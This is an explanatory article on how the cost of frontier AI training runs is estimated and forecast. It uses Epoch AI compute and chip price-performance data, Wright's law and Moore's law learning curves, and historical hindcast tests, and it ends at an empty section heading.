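# Learning-curve forecasts of AI hardware cost and the rising budget for frontier training runs

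## Cheaper compute and costlier training runs

The cost of training an artificial intelligence (AI) model depends mostly on how much computing it takes and how much computing a dollar buys. Each new generation of chips tends to offer more computing per dollar, and forecasters use learning curves to estimate how far that improvement will go. The largest training runs still cost several times more each year, because developers increase the amount of computing they use much faster than its price falls.

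### Counting the compute in a training run

A model like those behind ChatGPT is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. During a training run, the developer passes examples (mostly text, for a language model) through the model, measures how far its output is from the desired output, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. Repeating this across all the data occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months. Afterward, anyone with a copy of the finished parameters and suitable hardware can run the model without training it again.

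A training run's compute is the total amount of computation it uses, measured in FLOP. One FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as an addition or multiplication. FLOP/s, or FLOP per second, measures a chip's speed.

Developers often keep the compute of their models to themselves, so outsiders have to estimate it. Most of the estimates in circulation come from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute founded in 2021. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for its database of models, describes two main methods. When the model's size and the quantity of training data are known, the rule of thumb for a language model is

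compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training examples × passes over the data

where the examples are tokens, the word fragments into which software cuts text. The six comes from adding up two steps. Passing one token forward through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working backward to find out how each parameter should change takes about twice as many, so four more. OpenAI's GPT-3 of 2020 had 175 billion parameters, and Epoch AI puts its training at 3 × 10²³ FLOP. By the formula, a single pass over the data would have meant about 290 billion tokens.

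The other method estimates compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the running time, the chips' peak speed and their utilisation, which is the share of peak speed achieved in practice. Utilisation is typically 30–50% for large runs, since chips spend much of their time waiting for memory or for data from other chips. OpenAI disclosed that one version of ImageGPT, an early image model, took the equivalent of about 2,500 days on a single Nvidia V100 chip. At a peak of 1.25 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s and an assumed utilisation of 30%, that comes to 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

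Estimates of training compute can be far off. Epoch AI's 90% intervals extend a factor of 3 in either direction for its best estimates, a factor of 10 for middling ones and a factor of about 31 for those it labels speculative. The speculative group includes its estimate of roughly 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. A growth rate fitted to many models is more reliable than any single estimate, because random errors partly cancel and the trend spans several powers of ten. According to Epoch AI, the largest known training run as of September 2026 was xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than a thousand times GPT-3's compute.

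### AI chips and what a dollar buys

An AI chip is a processor used for AI that can do many multiplications at once. The main kinds are graphics processing units (GPUs), mostly made by Nvidia, and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Developers connect growing numbers of these chips to train models. Rahman's *AI training cluster sizes increased by more than 20x since 2016* compares a Google model that used 800 GPUs in 2016 with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which used 16,384 Nvidia H100s in 2024. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) describes training systems with more than 100,000 chips, which contain billions of dollars of hardware and use as much power as a medium-sized city.

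A chip's price or speed alone is of little use for estimating the cost of a training run. A more useful measure is price-performance, the computing speed per inflation-adjusted dollar of hardware. Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did at launch in 2016, after adjusting for inflation, but it is roughly 200 times as fast, and Epoch AI calculates that it delivers about 37 times as much performance per dollar. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) expresses price-performance in FLOP/s per dollar and links its rise to the falling cost of training AI systems, but that link holds only for a run of fixed size.

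Price-performance grew 49% a year from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025 (90% interval 36% to 66%) on Epoch AI's measure, which weights each chip by what buyers spent on it. It grew about 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. The data cover only twelve quarters and are dominated by that one switch, so they are weak evidence for a long-run rate.

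### Two rules for forecasting cost

Under Wright's law, the cost of a unit falls by a constant percentage, called the learning rate, each time cumulative production doubles. Mishina's *Learning by New Experiences* traces the law to 1936, when T. P. Wright, director of engineering at the aircraft maker Curtiss-Wright, published graphs of the cost of an airplane against its place in the production sequence. Mishina studies the B-17 bomber that Boeing built in Seattle. Direct labour per airframe fell from 142,837 hours in September 1941 to 15,316 in August 1944. The standard curve fitted to the data gives a fall of 27.9% per doubling, though Mishina warns that this simple fit is statistically unreliable.

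Wright's claim was narrower than the law now named after him. As Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer point out, it concerned a particular model of airplane made in a particular plant. Applying it to AI chips extends it to a whole industry whose product changes every couple of years.

Under the generalised Moore's law, the cost of a unit falls by a constant percentage each year, regardless of how much is produced. The law builds on Gordon Moore's 1965 finding that the number of transistors on a microchip grew exponentially with time, which the Caltech professor Carver Mead later named Moore's law, according to *Food Productivity Trends from Hybrid Corn* (2017), a study of technological progress in farming. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) extend the rule from transistors to any technology. They explain that Moore's law ties improvement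 to the passage of time, while Wright's law attributes it to effort and experience, using cumulative production as a proxy.

Suppose the learning rate is 20% and cumulative production doubles every year. Wright's law and Moore's law then both forecast a 20% fall in cost each year. If the next doubling takes two years, Wright's law forecasts a fall of only about 11% a year, while Moore's law still forecasts 20%. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) explains that the two laws give similar predictions in most industries because cumulative production grows so steadily. Their predictions may differ more for AI chips, because growth in the computing power sold each quarter slowed from roughly 6× a year in 2023 to about 2.5× a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's dashboard *Trends in AI* (last updated November 2026).

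### The budget identity

Whichever law describes the chips, it covers only one side of the cost of a run. The other side is how much compute the developer decides to use:

training budget = compute used ÷ compute bought per dollar

"Training budget" here means the cost of computing for one final training run. It excludes the substantial costs of staff and preliminary experiments. Epoch AI estimated that staff accounted for 29–49% of the cost of developing models such as GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra.

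By definition, the cost of a training run equals its compute divided by the compute a dollar buys, so the growth factor for cost is the growth factor for compute divided by the one for price-performance. On Epoch AI's dashboard, the training compute of frontier language models has grown 5× a year since 2020, and the price-performance of AI chips has grown 1.49× a year since 2023. Dividing 5 by 1.49 gives a training budget that grows about 3.4× a year, while Epoch AI states 3.5×.

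At these rates, the successor to a $10 million frontier run would use 125 times as much compute three years later. A dollar would buy 3.3 times as much compute by then, so the new run would cost about $380 million. On a logarithmic scale, cheaper chips account for about a quarter of the growth in compute and bigger budgets for the rest. Epoch AI also finds that most of the growth since 2010 has come from increased spending.

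The match between 3.4 and 3.5 is less precise than it looks. The two inputs cover different periods, and an older Epoch AI estimate of price-performance growth, 1.35× a year, would give budget growth of 3.7× a year. Epoch AI's 90% interval for compute growth is 4× to 6× a year. Combining opposite ends of that interval and the price-performance interval gives budget growth of 2.4× to 4.4× a year. This range is wider than a true 90% interval for budget growth, but it shows how uncertain the estimate is.

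The published rate has also changed over time. Meyer's *The cost of training AI could soon become too much to bear* (2024) reported that Epoch AI's director, Jaime Sevilla, did the same calculation with compute growing 4× a year and efficiency 1.3×, and found that cost roughly tripled each year. The 2024 edition of Epoch AI's *Machine Learning Trends* dashboard gave 2× to 3×. The estimates differ partly because they count different models as frontier. The 5× rate is for language models, whereas Epoch AI found in 2024 that compute for the ten most compute-intensive AI models of any kind had grown 4.2× a year since 2018.

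Company accounts provide a rough check that doesn't depend on the identity. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that Anthropic's total spending on compute is rising 4× a year and OpenAI's 3×. Those totals include experiments and the cost of serving customers, so they could grow faster or slower than the cost of a single run, but the growth rates are of the same order.

Run length and utilisation complicate the division. Price-performance is a speed per dollar, whereas the identity needs an amount of compute per dollar, and getting from one to the other takes two more factors:

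compute bought per dollar = (peak speed ÷ price) × utilisation × seconds of use

The seconds to count depend on whether the budget measures amortised or acquisition cost. Amortised cost covers only the share of the hardware's value that a run uses up, so the seconds are those of the chip's whole working life and the length of the run does not affect the cost. Acquisition cost is the full price of buying the hardware, so it depends heavily on the length of the run. A developer who trains for twice as long needs half as many chips for the same compute. Epoch AI finds that frontier language models' training time has grown about 1.4× a year since 2020. At that rate, acquisition cost would grow only about 2.4× a year (5 ÷ 1.49 ÷ 1.4), compared with 3.4× for amortised cost. Runs cannot lengthen forever, and if they stop getting longer, developers who want the same growth in compute will have to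 buy chips faster.

A separate breakdown by Epoch AI, covering models since 2018, shows how developers have obtained more compute. The number of chips per run grew 1.69× a year, training time 1.53× and the speed of each chip 1.41×. Utilisation rose perhaps 1.1× a year, based on only 22 models. If that gain is real and continues, it reduces budget growth from 3.4× to about 3× a year.

### Three meanings of access

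"Access to advanced AI" can mean the ability to train a frontier model, to reach a given capability some time after the frontier has passed it, or to use a model that someone else trained. Rising training budgets directly affect only the first of these. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) projected that, if the trend continued, the largest runs would cost more than a billion dollars by 2027 and only the best-funded organisations would be able to pay for them. Cheaper chips do not help a smaller developer train at the frontier, because the leaders buy the same chips and also spend more each year.

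Falling compute prices make a fixed capability affordable to more developers. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) models this with developers with different budgets. As compute efficiency improves, the developer with the largest budget reaches a given capability first. Further improvement later lets a developer with a moderate budget train a model with the same capability, which the paper calls the access effect. By then, the same improvement has let the large developer reach a higher level of performance, which the paper calls the performance effect. The number of developers who can reach an older capability may therefore grow while the number at the frontier shrinks.

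If hardware gains alone raise compute per dollar 1.49× a year, a developer with a tenth of the original budget could afford the same run after nearly six years. Better training methods, which Epoch AI estimates contribute a further factor of about 3 a year, shorten that wait considerably.

Observed lags are shorter still. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a May 2026 finding that open models trail the best closed ones by four months, and Epoch AI's *Data Insights* gives a lag of six to seven months for cyber capabilities in October 2026. These lags are more relevant to using a capability than to developing it. Once a developer releases an open-weight model, people who could never have paid for the training run can download its trained parameters and pay only for the hardware to run it. The lags do not measure how long a developer with little money must wait, because the companies behind leading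 open models can have large budgets.

Using a model costs a tiny fraction of what it costs to train one, and the price of a given level of performance has dropped quickly. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) find in *The Price of Progress* that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score fell by a factor of around 5 to 10 a year for frontier models, on tests that include knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They add that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks has come from more expensive models, so the best available performance need not get cheaper. Access also depends on the developer of a closed model, since customers can use it only for as long as the developer chooses to sell it to them.

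## How Wright's law turns production into a cost forecast

A Wright's law forecast requires the current cost, the learning rate and an estimate of future production. The arithmetic is simple, but deciding what to count as production is harder, and for AI chips that choice changes the forecast a great deal.

### From the formula to a forecast

Wright's law is a power law:

cost = a · x^(−w)

Here "cost" means the cost of one unit, x is cumulative production and a is the cost of the first unit. The exponent w measures how steeply cost falls as production accumulates. When cumulative production doubles from x to 2x, the cost changes by a factor of

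a · (2x)^(−w) ÷ [a · x^(−w)] = 2^(−w)

Both a and x cancel, so each doubling cuts the cost by the same percentage, however much the industry has already made. That percentage is the learning rate:

learning rate = 1 − 2^(−w)

An exponent of 0.32 corresponds to a learning rate of 20%. *Wright meets Markowitz* (Way, Lafond and colleagues, 2018) cites a 1984 survey in which the vast majority of learning rates lay between 5% and 40%, or exponents between about 0.07 and 0.7. Minerals and fossil fuels mostly have exponents near zero, because their costs have not fallen much over the long run.

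The forecast uses only the ratio of future to present production:

future cost = present cost × (future x ÷ present x)^(−w)

With a 20% learning rate, a tenfold increase in cumulative production cuts the cost by slightly more than half. A young industry can increase its cumulative production tenfold in a few years, but an old one may need decades, because each doubling takes as much new production as all earlier production combined.

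A high learning rate therefore doesn't imply fast progress. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* gives an exponent of 2.59 for milk, equivalent to a learning rate of 83%. But cumulative milk production grew only 0.7% a year, so the next doubling would take about a century. The milk series, which measures performance rather than cost, improved about 2% a year.

To estimate w, many studies plot the logarithm of cost against the logarithm of cumulative production and draw a straight line, whose slope is −w. The 2017 paper works with yearly changes instead. If X is one year's change in ln x and Y is the same year's change in ln cost, then

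w = −ΣXY ÷ ΣX²

where Σ means a sum over all the years. The two methods treat shocks differently. A line through the levels implies that cost will return to the line after a bad year. With yearly changes, the effect of a bad year persists, and the next forecast starts from wherever the cost now stands.

### When Wright's law and Moore's law agree

Suppose that cumulative production grows at a steady rate r and cost falls at a steady rate μ. Both are continuous rates, the natural logarithms of yearly growth factors, so production that grows 2.5× a year has r = ln 2.5 = 0.92. After t years,

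x = x₀ · e^(rt)

cost = c₀ · e^(−μt)

where x₀ and c₀ are the starting values. The first equation gives t = ln(x ÷ x₀) ÷ r. Substituting this into the second removes time altogether:

cost = c₀ · (x ÷ x₀)^(−μ/r)

This is Wright's law with w = μ/r. The result is called Sahal's identity, after Sahal, who first pointed it out in 1979.

Cost falls at rate μ every year under the generalised Moore's law and at rate w × r under Wright's law. As long as r stays the same, w × r equals μ, so the two forecasts are identical.

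The identity also means that a good fit is weak evidence of learning. Any cost that falls exponentially will follow Wright's law when plotted against any quantity that grows exponentially, even if the two are unrelated. Cumulative production usually grows steadily, because a running total smooths out good and bad years. In the 2017 paper's data on primary magnesium, the yearly growth rate had a standard deviation of 0.63 for production and 0.21 for cumulative production.

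### Transistors and memory chips

The technologies in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* include two that are closely related to AI chips. Over 38 years of data, the cost of a transistor fell at a rate of 0.498, or 39% a year, while cumulative production grew at 0.582, or 79% a year. Sahal's identity gives

w = 0.498 ÷ 0.582 = 0.856

The paper's direct fit gives an exponent of 0.849, so cost fell by about 44% with each doubling of cumulative production. The two exponents differ slightly because the direct fit gives more weight to years when production grew fast, whereas the identity divides one average by the other.

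The paper has 37 years of data on DRAM, the main working memory of computers. Cost fell at a rate of 0.446, or 36% a year, while cumulative production grew at 0.634, or 89% a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an exponent of 0.703, and the direct fit gives 0.680, for a learning rate of about 38%.

These learning rates are high by historical standards, and cumulative production of both transistors and DRAM doubled in a little over a year. Solar panels had a learning rate of 23% by the same method, and their cumulative production took about twice as long to double.

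### A learning rate for AI chips

The same calculation works for AI chips with two growth rates from Epoch AI. Epoch AI finds that price-performance has grown 1.49× a year since 2023. The cost of a unit of computing speed is the inverse of price-performance, so it has fallen at μ = ln 1.49 = 0.40, or 33% a year. On Epoch AI's dashboard, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5× a year since 2024, so r = 0.92. Then

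w = 0.40 ÷ 0.92 ≈ 0.44

learning rate = 1 − 2^(−0.44) ≈ 26%

This learning rate is an illustration, not a published estimate. Epoch AI's 90% interval for price-performance growth, 36% to 66% a year, would by itself imply a learning rate of 21% to 32%. The assumptions behind the calculation add more uncertainty than this interval does.

The three years of data do not look like a smooth learning curve. Before Nvidia's Blackwell chips arrived, price-performance grew about 6% a year and sales of computing power grew as much as 6× a year, which implies a learning rate of about 2%. Afterward, price-performance grew roughly 2× a year and sales roughly 2.5×, which implies a learning rate of about 41%. So price-performance barely improved when experience was growing fastest. A forecaster would need data from several chip generations to separate the learning rate from the effect of when products launched.

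Another problem is that the data in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* record what the final buyer pays, not what the chip costs to produce. If Nvidia cut its profit margin, price-performance would rise even if nobody had learned to make chips more cheaply, and a higher margin could hide a real fall in production costs.

A change in the mix of suppliers can also look like learning. For Google and Amazon, Epoch AI uses what the companies pay their manufacturing partners, which is closer to cost. In late 2025, Google's TPU v6e offered about 5.9 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's H100, compared with 2.3 times for Nvidia's GB300. A shift of spending from Nvidia to Google would therefore raise average performance per dollar even if no chip became cheaper. Many of the historical series have a similar weakness, because they also use prices where cost data are unavailable.

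The two growth rates also share some of their inputs. Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's sales by dividing the company's revenue among chip types at estimated prices. A percentage error in an estimated price distorts both growth rates if it changes over time, but affects neither if it stays the same every year.

The calculation also assumes that cumulative sales grow as fast as quarterly sales. This is true if sales have always grown at the same rate, but growth in AI chip sales slowed sharply after 2023. After a slowdown, cumulative sales grow faster than quarterly sales for a while, because the total is still small compared with what the industry now sells each year. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, while the amount added was 2.7 times that of 2024. Using 3× instead of 2.5× for annual cumulative growth lowers the learning rate to 22%.

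A longer record gives about the same result. Epoch AI found that the computing power available from Nvidia chips grew about 2.3× a year between 2019 and the end of 2024. Combined with its older estimate of 1.35× annual growth in price-performance, this also implies a learning rate of 22%. The agreement is only mildly reassuring, because the two growth rates come from different sets of chips.

### What to count as experience

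A more basic objection concerns the unit. Computing power sold equals the money spent on chips multiplied by the computing power each dollar buys. In continuous rates, with s for the growth of inflation-adjusted spending,

r = s + μ

w = μ ÷ (s + μ)

The measure of experience therefore already includes the improvement that Wright's law is supposed to explain. If spending is growing and price-performance is improving, w must lie between 0 and 1, and the learning rate between 0% and 50%, even if chips improved for reasons unrelated to how many the industry made. If spending were flat, the learning rate would be exactly 50%, whether chips improved by 5% a year or 500%.

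For AI chips, 2.5 ÷ 1.49 implies that spending grows about 1.7× a year. In Epoch AI's data, inflation-adjusted spending rose from about $22 billion in the first quarter of 2024 to $51 billion in the third quarter of 2025, which is also about 1.7× a year.

The transistor data have the same flaw. Production grew at 0.585 a year and the cost per transistor fell at 0.498, so the total cost of the transistors made each year grew at only 0.087. Buyers took about 80% more transistors each year for about 9% more money. The falling price may have caused much of the growth in experience, a possibility that *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* deliberately leaves out of its model.

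Counting chips avoids the circularity. Epoch AI's estimates for Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei add up to about 1.75 million chips sold in the first quarter of 2024 and 2.70 million in the third quarter of 2025, which is growth of only 1.34× a year. With price-performance still growing at 1.49× a year, Sahal's identity gives an exponent of 1.37 and a learning rate of 61%, well above the usual range.

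But quarterly sales don't track cumulative production well here. The running total since the start of 2022 rose from 4.9 million chips to 19.3 million over the same period, or about 2.5× a year. The end figure is consistent with Epoch AI's rounded count of 20 million chips shipped by late 2025. Using the running total brings the learning rate back to 26%, though the match with the first estimate is a coincidence.

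The cumulative sales figures are more believable than the quarterly ones. Cumulative sales could have grown at the same 1.34× a year as quarterly sales only if the industry had sold about 24 million chips before 2024, but Epoch AI counts 3.2 million for 2022 and 2023. Its count leaves out chips sold before 2022, and it covers Google only from late 2022 and Amazon, AMD and Huawei only from 2024, so the cumulative total starts too low and grows too fast. If the count missed 2 million chips, the learning rate would be about 31%.

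The table shows how the result depends on the measure of experience when price-performance grows 1.49× a year throughout.

| Measure of experience | Growth per year | Exponent w | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power sold per quarter, since 2024 | 2.5× | 0.44 | 26% |
| World stock of AI computing power, 2025 | 3× | 0.36 | 22% |
| Chips sold per quarter, early 2024 to late 2025 | 1.34× | 1.37 | 61% |
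| All chips sold since 2022 | 2.5× | 0.44 | 26% |
| All chips sold since 2022, plus 2 million uncounted | 2.1× | 0.53 | 31% |
| Inflation-adjusted spending on chips | 1.7× | 0.77 | 41% |

Counting chips has a drawback too, because it treats unlike products as equal. An Amazon Trainium2 at about $4,000 counts as much as an Nvidia B300 at $43,000. Unit shipments and computing power can also diverge quickly. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 65% more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, while the computing power shipped doubled.

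The estimates run from about 20% to 40%, excluding the 61%, which rests on an implausible sales history. That range is too wide to establish a learning rate specific to AI chips. It shows little more than that their rate is broadly similar to those of the technologies in earlier studies.

### When sales slow down

Wright's law and Moore's law give different forecasts once production growth changes. Suppose that growth in the computing power sold slows from 2.5× to 1.5× a year and cumulative growth slows with it. With w = 0.44, Wright's law gives price-performance growth of

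1.5^0.44 ≈ 1.19

or about 19% a year. Moore's law still gives 49%. After five years a dollar would buy 2.4 times as much computing speed under Wright's law and 7.3 times as much under Moore's law.

The slowdown would take time to affect prices. If sales had been growing 2.5× a year and then slowed to 1.5×, cumulative sales would still more than double in the first year. Wright's law would then give price-performance growth of 39% in the first year, 29% in the second and 21% in the fifth. After five years, a dollar would buy 3.3 times as much performance, less than half the Moore's law forecast.

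There is no firm sign yet of a slowdown on that scale. Epoch AI has found some evidence that growth in the computing power sold has slowed further since 2024, but the change is not statistically significant and may only be a lull between chip generations.

Wright's law also links the price of computing to the amount that buyers spend. Rearranging the earlier formula for w gives

μ = s × w ÷ (1 − w)

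With w = 0.44, price-performance grows at a little over three-quarters of the rate of spending, when both are measured as continuous rates. The current 49% annual growth in price-performance corresponds to spending growth of about 68% a year. In the scenario where sales growth slows to 1.5×, spending would grow only about 26% a year. If spending stopped growing, chips would still get cheaper because factories would keep adding to cumulative production. But each doubling of cumulative production would take longer than the last, so the yearly improvement would shrink toward zero.

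If production does drive cost down, cheaper computing depends partly on rising budgets, because the money that developers and cloud companies spend on chips for larger training runs also pays for the production that makes the next chips cheaper. Cutting that spending would immediately reduce the amount of computing bought and then slow the fall in its price. But training is only one use of AI chips, so strong demand from customers using finished models could keep production growing even if training budgets levelled off.

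Way and colleagues study this feedback in a model of an investor choosing between two technologies. Buying more of a technology that follows Wright's law makes it cheaper, whereas buying a share normally does nothing to improve the company. The feedback can make it better to put most of the money into one technology than to divide it evenly. It can also cause a small change in conditions to switch the best choice from one technology to the other.

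Under Moore's law, chips get cheaper at the same rate regardless of how many are bought. This makes it more convenient than Wright's law if the industry carries on as before, because it needs no forecast of production. But it cannot be used to estimate how export controls or a funding squeeze would affect chip prices. Wright's law can, but only if production causes the fall in cost, which the fitted curve alone cannot establish.

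### How far off a forecast can be

Even when cost keeps falling at the same average rate, individual years vary, and forecasts go wrong. Under the generalised Moore's law, the expected squared error of a forecast is

E² = K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The error E is the difference between the natural logarithms of the actual and forecast costs. K is the standard deviation of the yearly changes in log cost, τ is the number of years ahead, and m is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the trend. Farmer and Lafond applied the formula to technology costs in 2016.

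The two terms in the brackets come from separate sources of error. Each future year adds a random shock with variance K², so τ years of shocks add up to K²τ. The forecaster also has to estimate the trend by averaging m past yearly changes, and this average has variance K²/m. An error in the trend repeats every year, so after τ years the error is τ times as large and its variance is τ² times as large, or K²τ²/m. This second term grows faster than the first and exceeds it once the forecast covers more years than the past data, that is, when τ is greater than m.

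For transistors, K is 0.24. With five past changes and a five-year forecast,

E² = 0.24² × (5 + 25/5) = 0.576

E = 0.76

and e^0.76 ≈ 2.1. One standard deviation is thus a factor of about 2.1 in either direction. The transistor trend implies a twelvefold fall in cost over five years, and the one-standard-deviation range runs from a 5.6-fold fall to a 26-fold fall. If errors follow a normal distribution, about a third of outcomes would land outside even that range. DRAM prices were more erratic, with K = 0.38, and the same calculation gives a factor of about 3.4.

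More historical data improves the forecast only up to a point. Using all 37 yearly changes in the transistor data would reduce the factor from 2.1 to 1.8. Even if we knew the trend perfectly, the factor would still be 1.7, because we can't know future shocks. For a forecast ten years ahead based on five past changes, the factor is 3.7.

The basic formula also assumes that one year's shock doesn't affect the next year's. Across the 51 technologies in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, about a fifth of each shock carries over to the following year on average. Allowing for that raises the five-year transistor figure to about 2.3. In the transistor series alone, shocks tend to reverse slightly the following year, so 2.1 may be more accurate for transistors.

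When cumulative production grows steadily, the same formula applies to Wright's law, except that K becomes the standard deviation of the cost changes that production growth does not explain. K is 0.226 for transistors, compared with 0.240 without production data, and 0.380 for DRAM, compared with 0.383. Production growth explained almost none of the year-to-year variation in cost. Less steady production growth would have allowed a more precise estimate of w, but most industries grow too smoothly for that.

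The Wright's law formula also takes future production as an input, which forecasters have to predict. For AI chips, the difference between sales growth of 1.5× and 2.5× a year affects the cost forecast more than most of the uncertainty in the learning rate.

The record for AI chips is too short to estimate K reliably. As a rough illustration, Epoch AI finds that chips bought in 2024 offered 23% more performance per dollar than those bought in 2023, and that chips bought in 2025 offered 91% more than those bought in 2024. Those two changes give K = 0.31. Extending their average for five years gives an 8.5-fold improvement, with a one-standard-deviation range from 2.3-fold to 31-fold. If sales slow as in the earlier scenario, Wright's law gives forecasts of 2.4-fold and 3.3-fold, which are both inside that range. Five years of prices after a slowdown might therefore not show which law gave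 the better forecast.

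## Tests of learning curves on past technologies

A few years of AI chip prices cannot show which law forecasts better, but other industries have decades of records. Researchers have tested forecasts against those records to see how accurate they would have been. They have also looked for cases in which production changed for reasons unrelated to cost, because only such cases can show whether making more of a product lowers its cost.

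### Replaying old forecasts

In a hindcast, a researcher picks a year in the past, fits a rule to the data available by then, forecasts the cost in later years and compares the forecasts with the actual costs. Repeating this from every possible starting year produces dozens of forecasts, even from a fairly short series.

Nagy and colleagues tested six forecasting rules, some named after the researchers who proposed them, on 62 technologies, from transistors to beer. They used every series they could find that had a constant unit of output and at least ten consecutive years of data on both production and cost (or price). The longest series ran for 39 years.

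| Rule | Cost depends on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wright | Cumulative production | Best forecasts |
| Wright with a lag | Cumulative production a year earlier | Similar to Wright |
| Moore, generalised | Time | Close behind, weaker at long range |
| Goddard | Annual production | Weaker at short range |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | Cumulative and annual production | Weaker at long range |
| Nordhaus | Cumulative production and time | Large, erratic errors |

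Wright's law gave the most accurate forecasts, but only by a small margin. The evidence that errors grow faster under Moore's law was only borderline statistically significant, and the differences in error between rules were about a tenth the size of those between technologies. A forecaster would therefore gain more from knowing how predictable a technology is than from picking the right rule.

The Nordhaus rule, which uses both cumulative production and time to predict cost, fitted past data well but forecast badly, so the researchers left it out of the final comparison. Cumulative production and time usually rise together, which makes their effects on cost hard to separate. Small quirks in the data then determine how much of the fall in cost is attributed to each, and the forecast goes wrong when those quirks don't recur.

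Goddard's rule attributes progress purely to economies of scale, so unit cost falls as output grows, regardless of past experience. It did only a little worse than Wright's law, so scale may explain much of the fall in cost. Industries where annual production dropped would be the best place to separate scale from experience, but the database has hardly any.

Nagy and colleagues measured each error as the absolute difference between the logarithms of the forecast cost and the actual cost. The square root of this error grew roughly in a straight line, by about 0.025 for each further year:

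√error ≈ starting value + 0.025 × years ahead

The error itself therefore grows faster and faster. If the square root of the error, measured in base-10 logarithms, starts at 0.2, it reaches 0.45 after ten years and 0.7 after twenty. The typical forecast is then off by a factor of 1.1 at the start, 1.6 after ten years and 3.1 after twenty.

*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* repeated the exercise with 51 technologies and much less historical data. Each forecast used five yearly changes in cost and production, started from the latest known cost and extended up to 20 years ahead. Transistor costs are far more erratic than the cost of beer, so the study divided each forecast error by the volatility of that technology's costs before combining the errors.

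In the vast majority of cases, forecasts from Wright's law and Moore's law missed in the same direction and by a similar amount. Wright's law was only slightly more accurate, and its advantage was clearest at the longest horizons, where there are few forecasts to compare.

Even that slight advantage overstates how well Wright's law would do in practice, because the test used actual future production. A real forecaster would have to predict production, and errors in that prediction could easily eliminate the difference. An earlier study by Alberth (2008) found Wright's law vastly superior, but the two larger tests do not support this.

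The 2017 study also simulated technologies that follow Wright's law apart from random shocks. The real errors were about as large as the simulated ones, which is good evidence that the error formula in the previous section gives sensible ranges. It is weaker evidence for the law itself, since the study did not test whether a false law could have produced the same errors.

Both databases probably make the laws look more accurate than they are. They come largely from published experience curves, and a researcher who finds no relation between cost and production has less reason to publish a curve. The study of 51 technologies also excluded any without a significant rate of improvement and growing production. Many of the 51 are chemicals from a 1972 collection by the Boston Consulting Group. The hindcasts show how well the laws work for technologies that kept improving, but they give little idea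 of how often improvement stalls.

### Why steady growth hides the difference

By Sahal's identity, the two laws agree when cumulative production grows steadily. The 2017 study derives an approximate formula for how much a running total smooths the ups and downs of production:

variance of cumulative growth ≈ variance of production growth × tanh(g/2)

Here g is the average growth rate of production, and tanh(g/2), the hyperbolic tangent of g/2, is close to g/2 when g is small. If production grows about 10% a year, the standard deviation of growth in cumulative production is less than a quarter of the standard deviation of growth in production.

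Steady growth also makes the learning rate harder to estimate. Under Wright's law, the trend-error term τ²/m in the error formula gains a factor of

r² ÷ (r² + v²)

where r is the average growth rate of cumulative production and v is its standard deviation from year to year, assuming that the average stays the same in the future. For ethylene, r is 0.114 and v is 0.005, so the factor is 0.998 and production data barely help. For primary magnesium, r is 0.158 and v is 0.211. The factor is 0.36, so knowing production removes almost two-thirds of that part of the squared error. But magnesium is unusual. In only six of the 51 technologies is v more than half of r.

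Nagy and colleagues suspect that the advantage of Wright's law would grow over longer periods. Information technologies have improved at an accelerating rate over many decades, which a rule with a constant yearly rate does not capture.

### A forecast of solar costs

Hindcasts are also limited because researchers choose their methods after the outcomes are known. A published forecast is a harder test. Nagy and colleagues published one for electricity from home solar panels, fitting the generalised Moore's law to costs from 1977 to 2009. They forecast a cost of 6 cents per kilowatt-hour (kWh) in 2020, with a range of 3 to 12 cents, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11. Coal-fired electricity cost roughly 5 cents per kWh at the power plant at the time.

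The forecast had solar costs falling, although they had risen in the late 2000s, partly because materials had become more expensive. Industry experts expected the rise to be short-lived. The forecasting method built in the same assumption, because it fitted a line through the cost levels and the forecast dropped back to that line within a year. The 2017 study's method would have carried the rise forward. Anyone forecasting from the rise in AI chip rents in 2026 also has to choose whether to treat it as temporary or carry it forward.

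The rise in solar costs proved temporary. The International Renewable Energy Agency estimated that the average cost of electricity from new large solar plants worldwide fell 85% between 2010 and 2020, to about 5.7 cents/kWh. Nagy and colleagues put the cost of industrial-scale solar at about two-thirds of the residential cost. Scaling their forecast by that ratio gives 4 cents/kWh, with a range of 2 to 8. The agency's 2020 estimate is within that range but above 4 cents.

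Home systems, the actual subject of the forecast, did worse. The investment bank Lazard put the unsubsidised cost of their electricity in the United States at about 15 to 23 cents/kWh in 2020. Adjusting for roughly 20% inflation since 2009 gives about 12.5 to 19 cents, or two to three times the central forecast. Costs vary with sunshine, wages and interest rates, so the result would differ in other countries. As *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* points out, panels are only part of the cost of solar electricity, and cheaper panels do little to reduce what a household pays for installation.

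The miss is less serious than it looks, because the published range marks the expected size of the error, not a confidence interval. If errors follow a normal distribution, about half of all outcomes should fall outside that range. The forecast was right about the direction and the temporary price rise, but too optimistic about the product it named.

### Does production cause the fall in cost?

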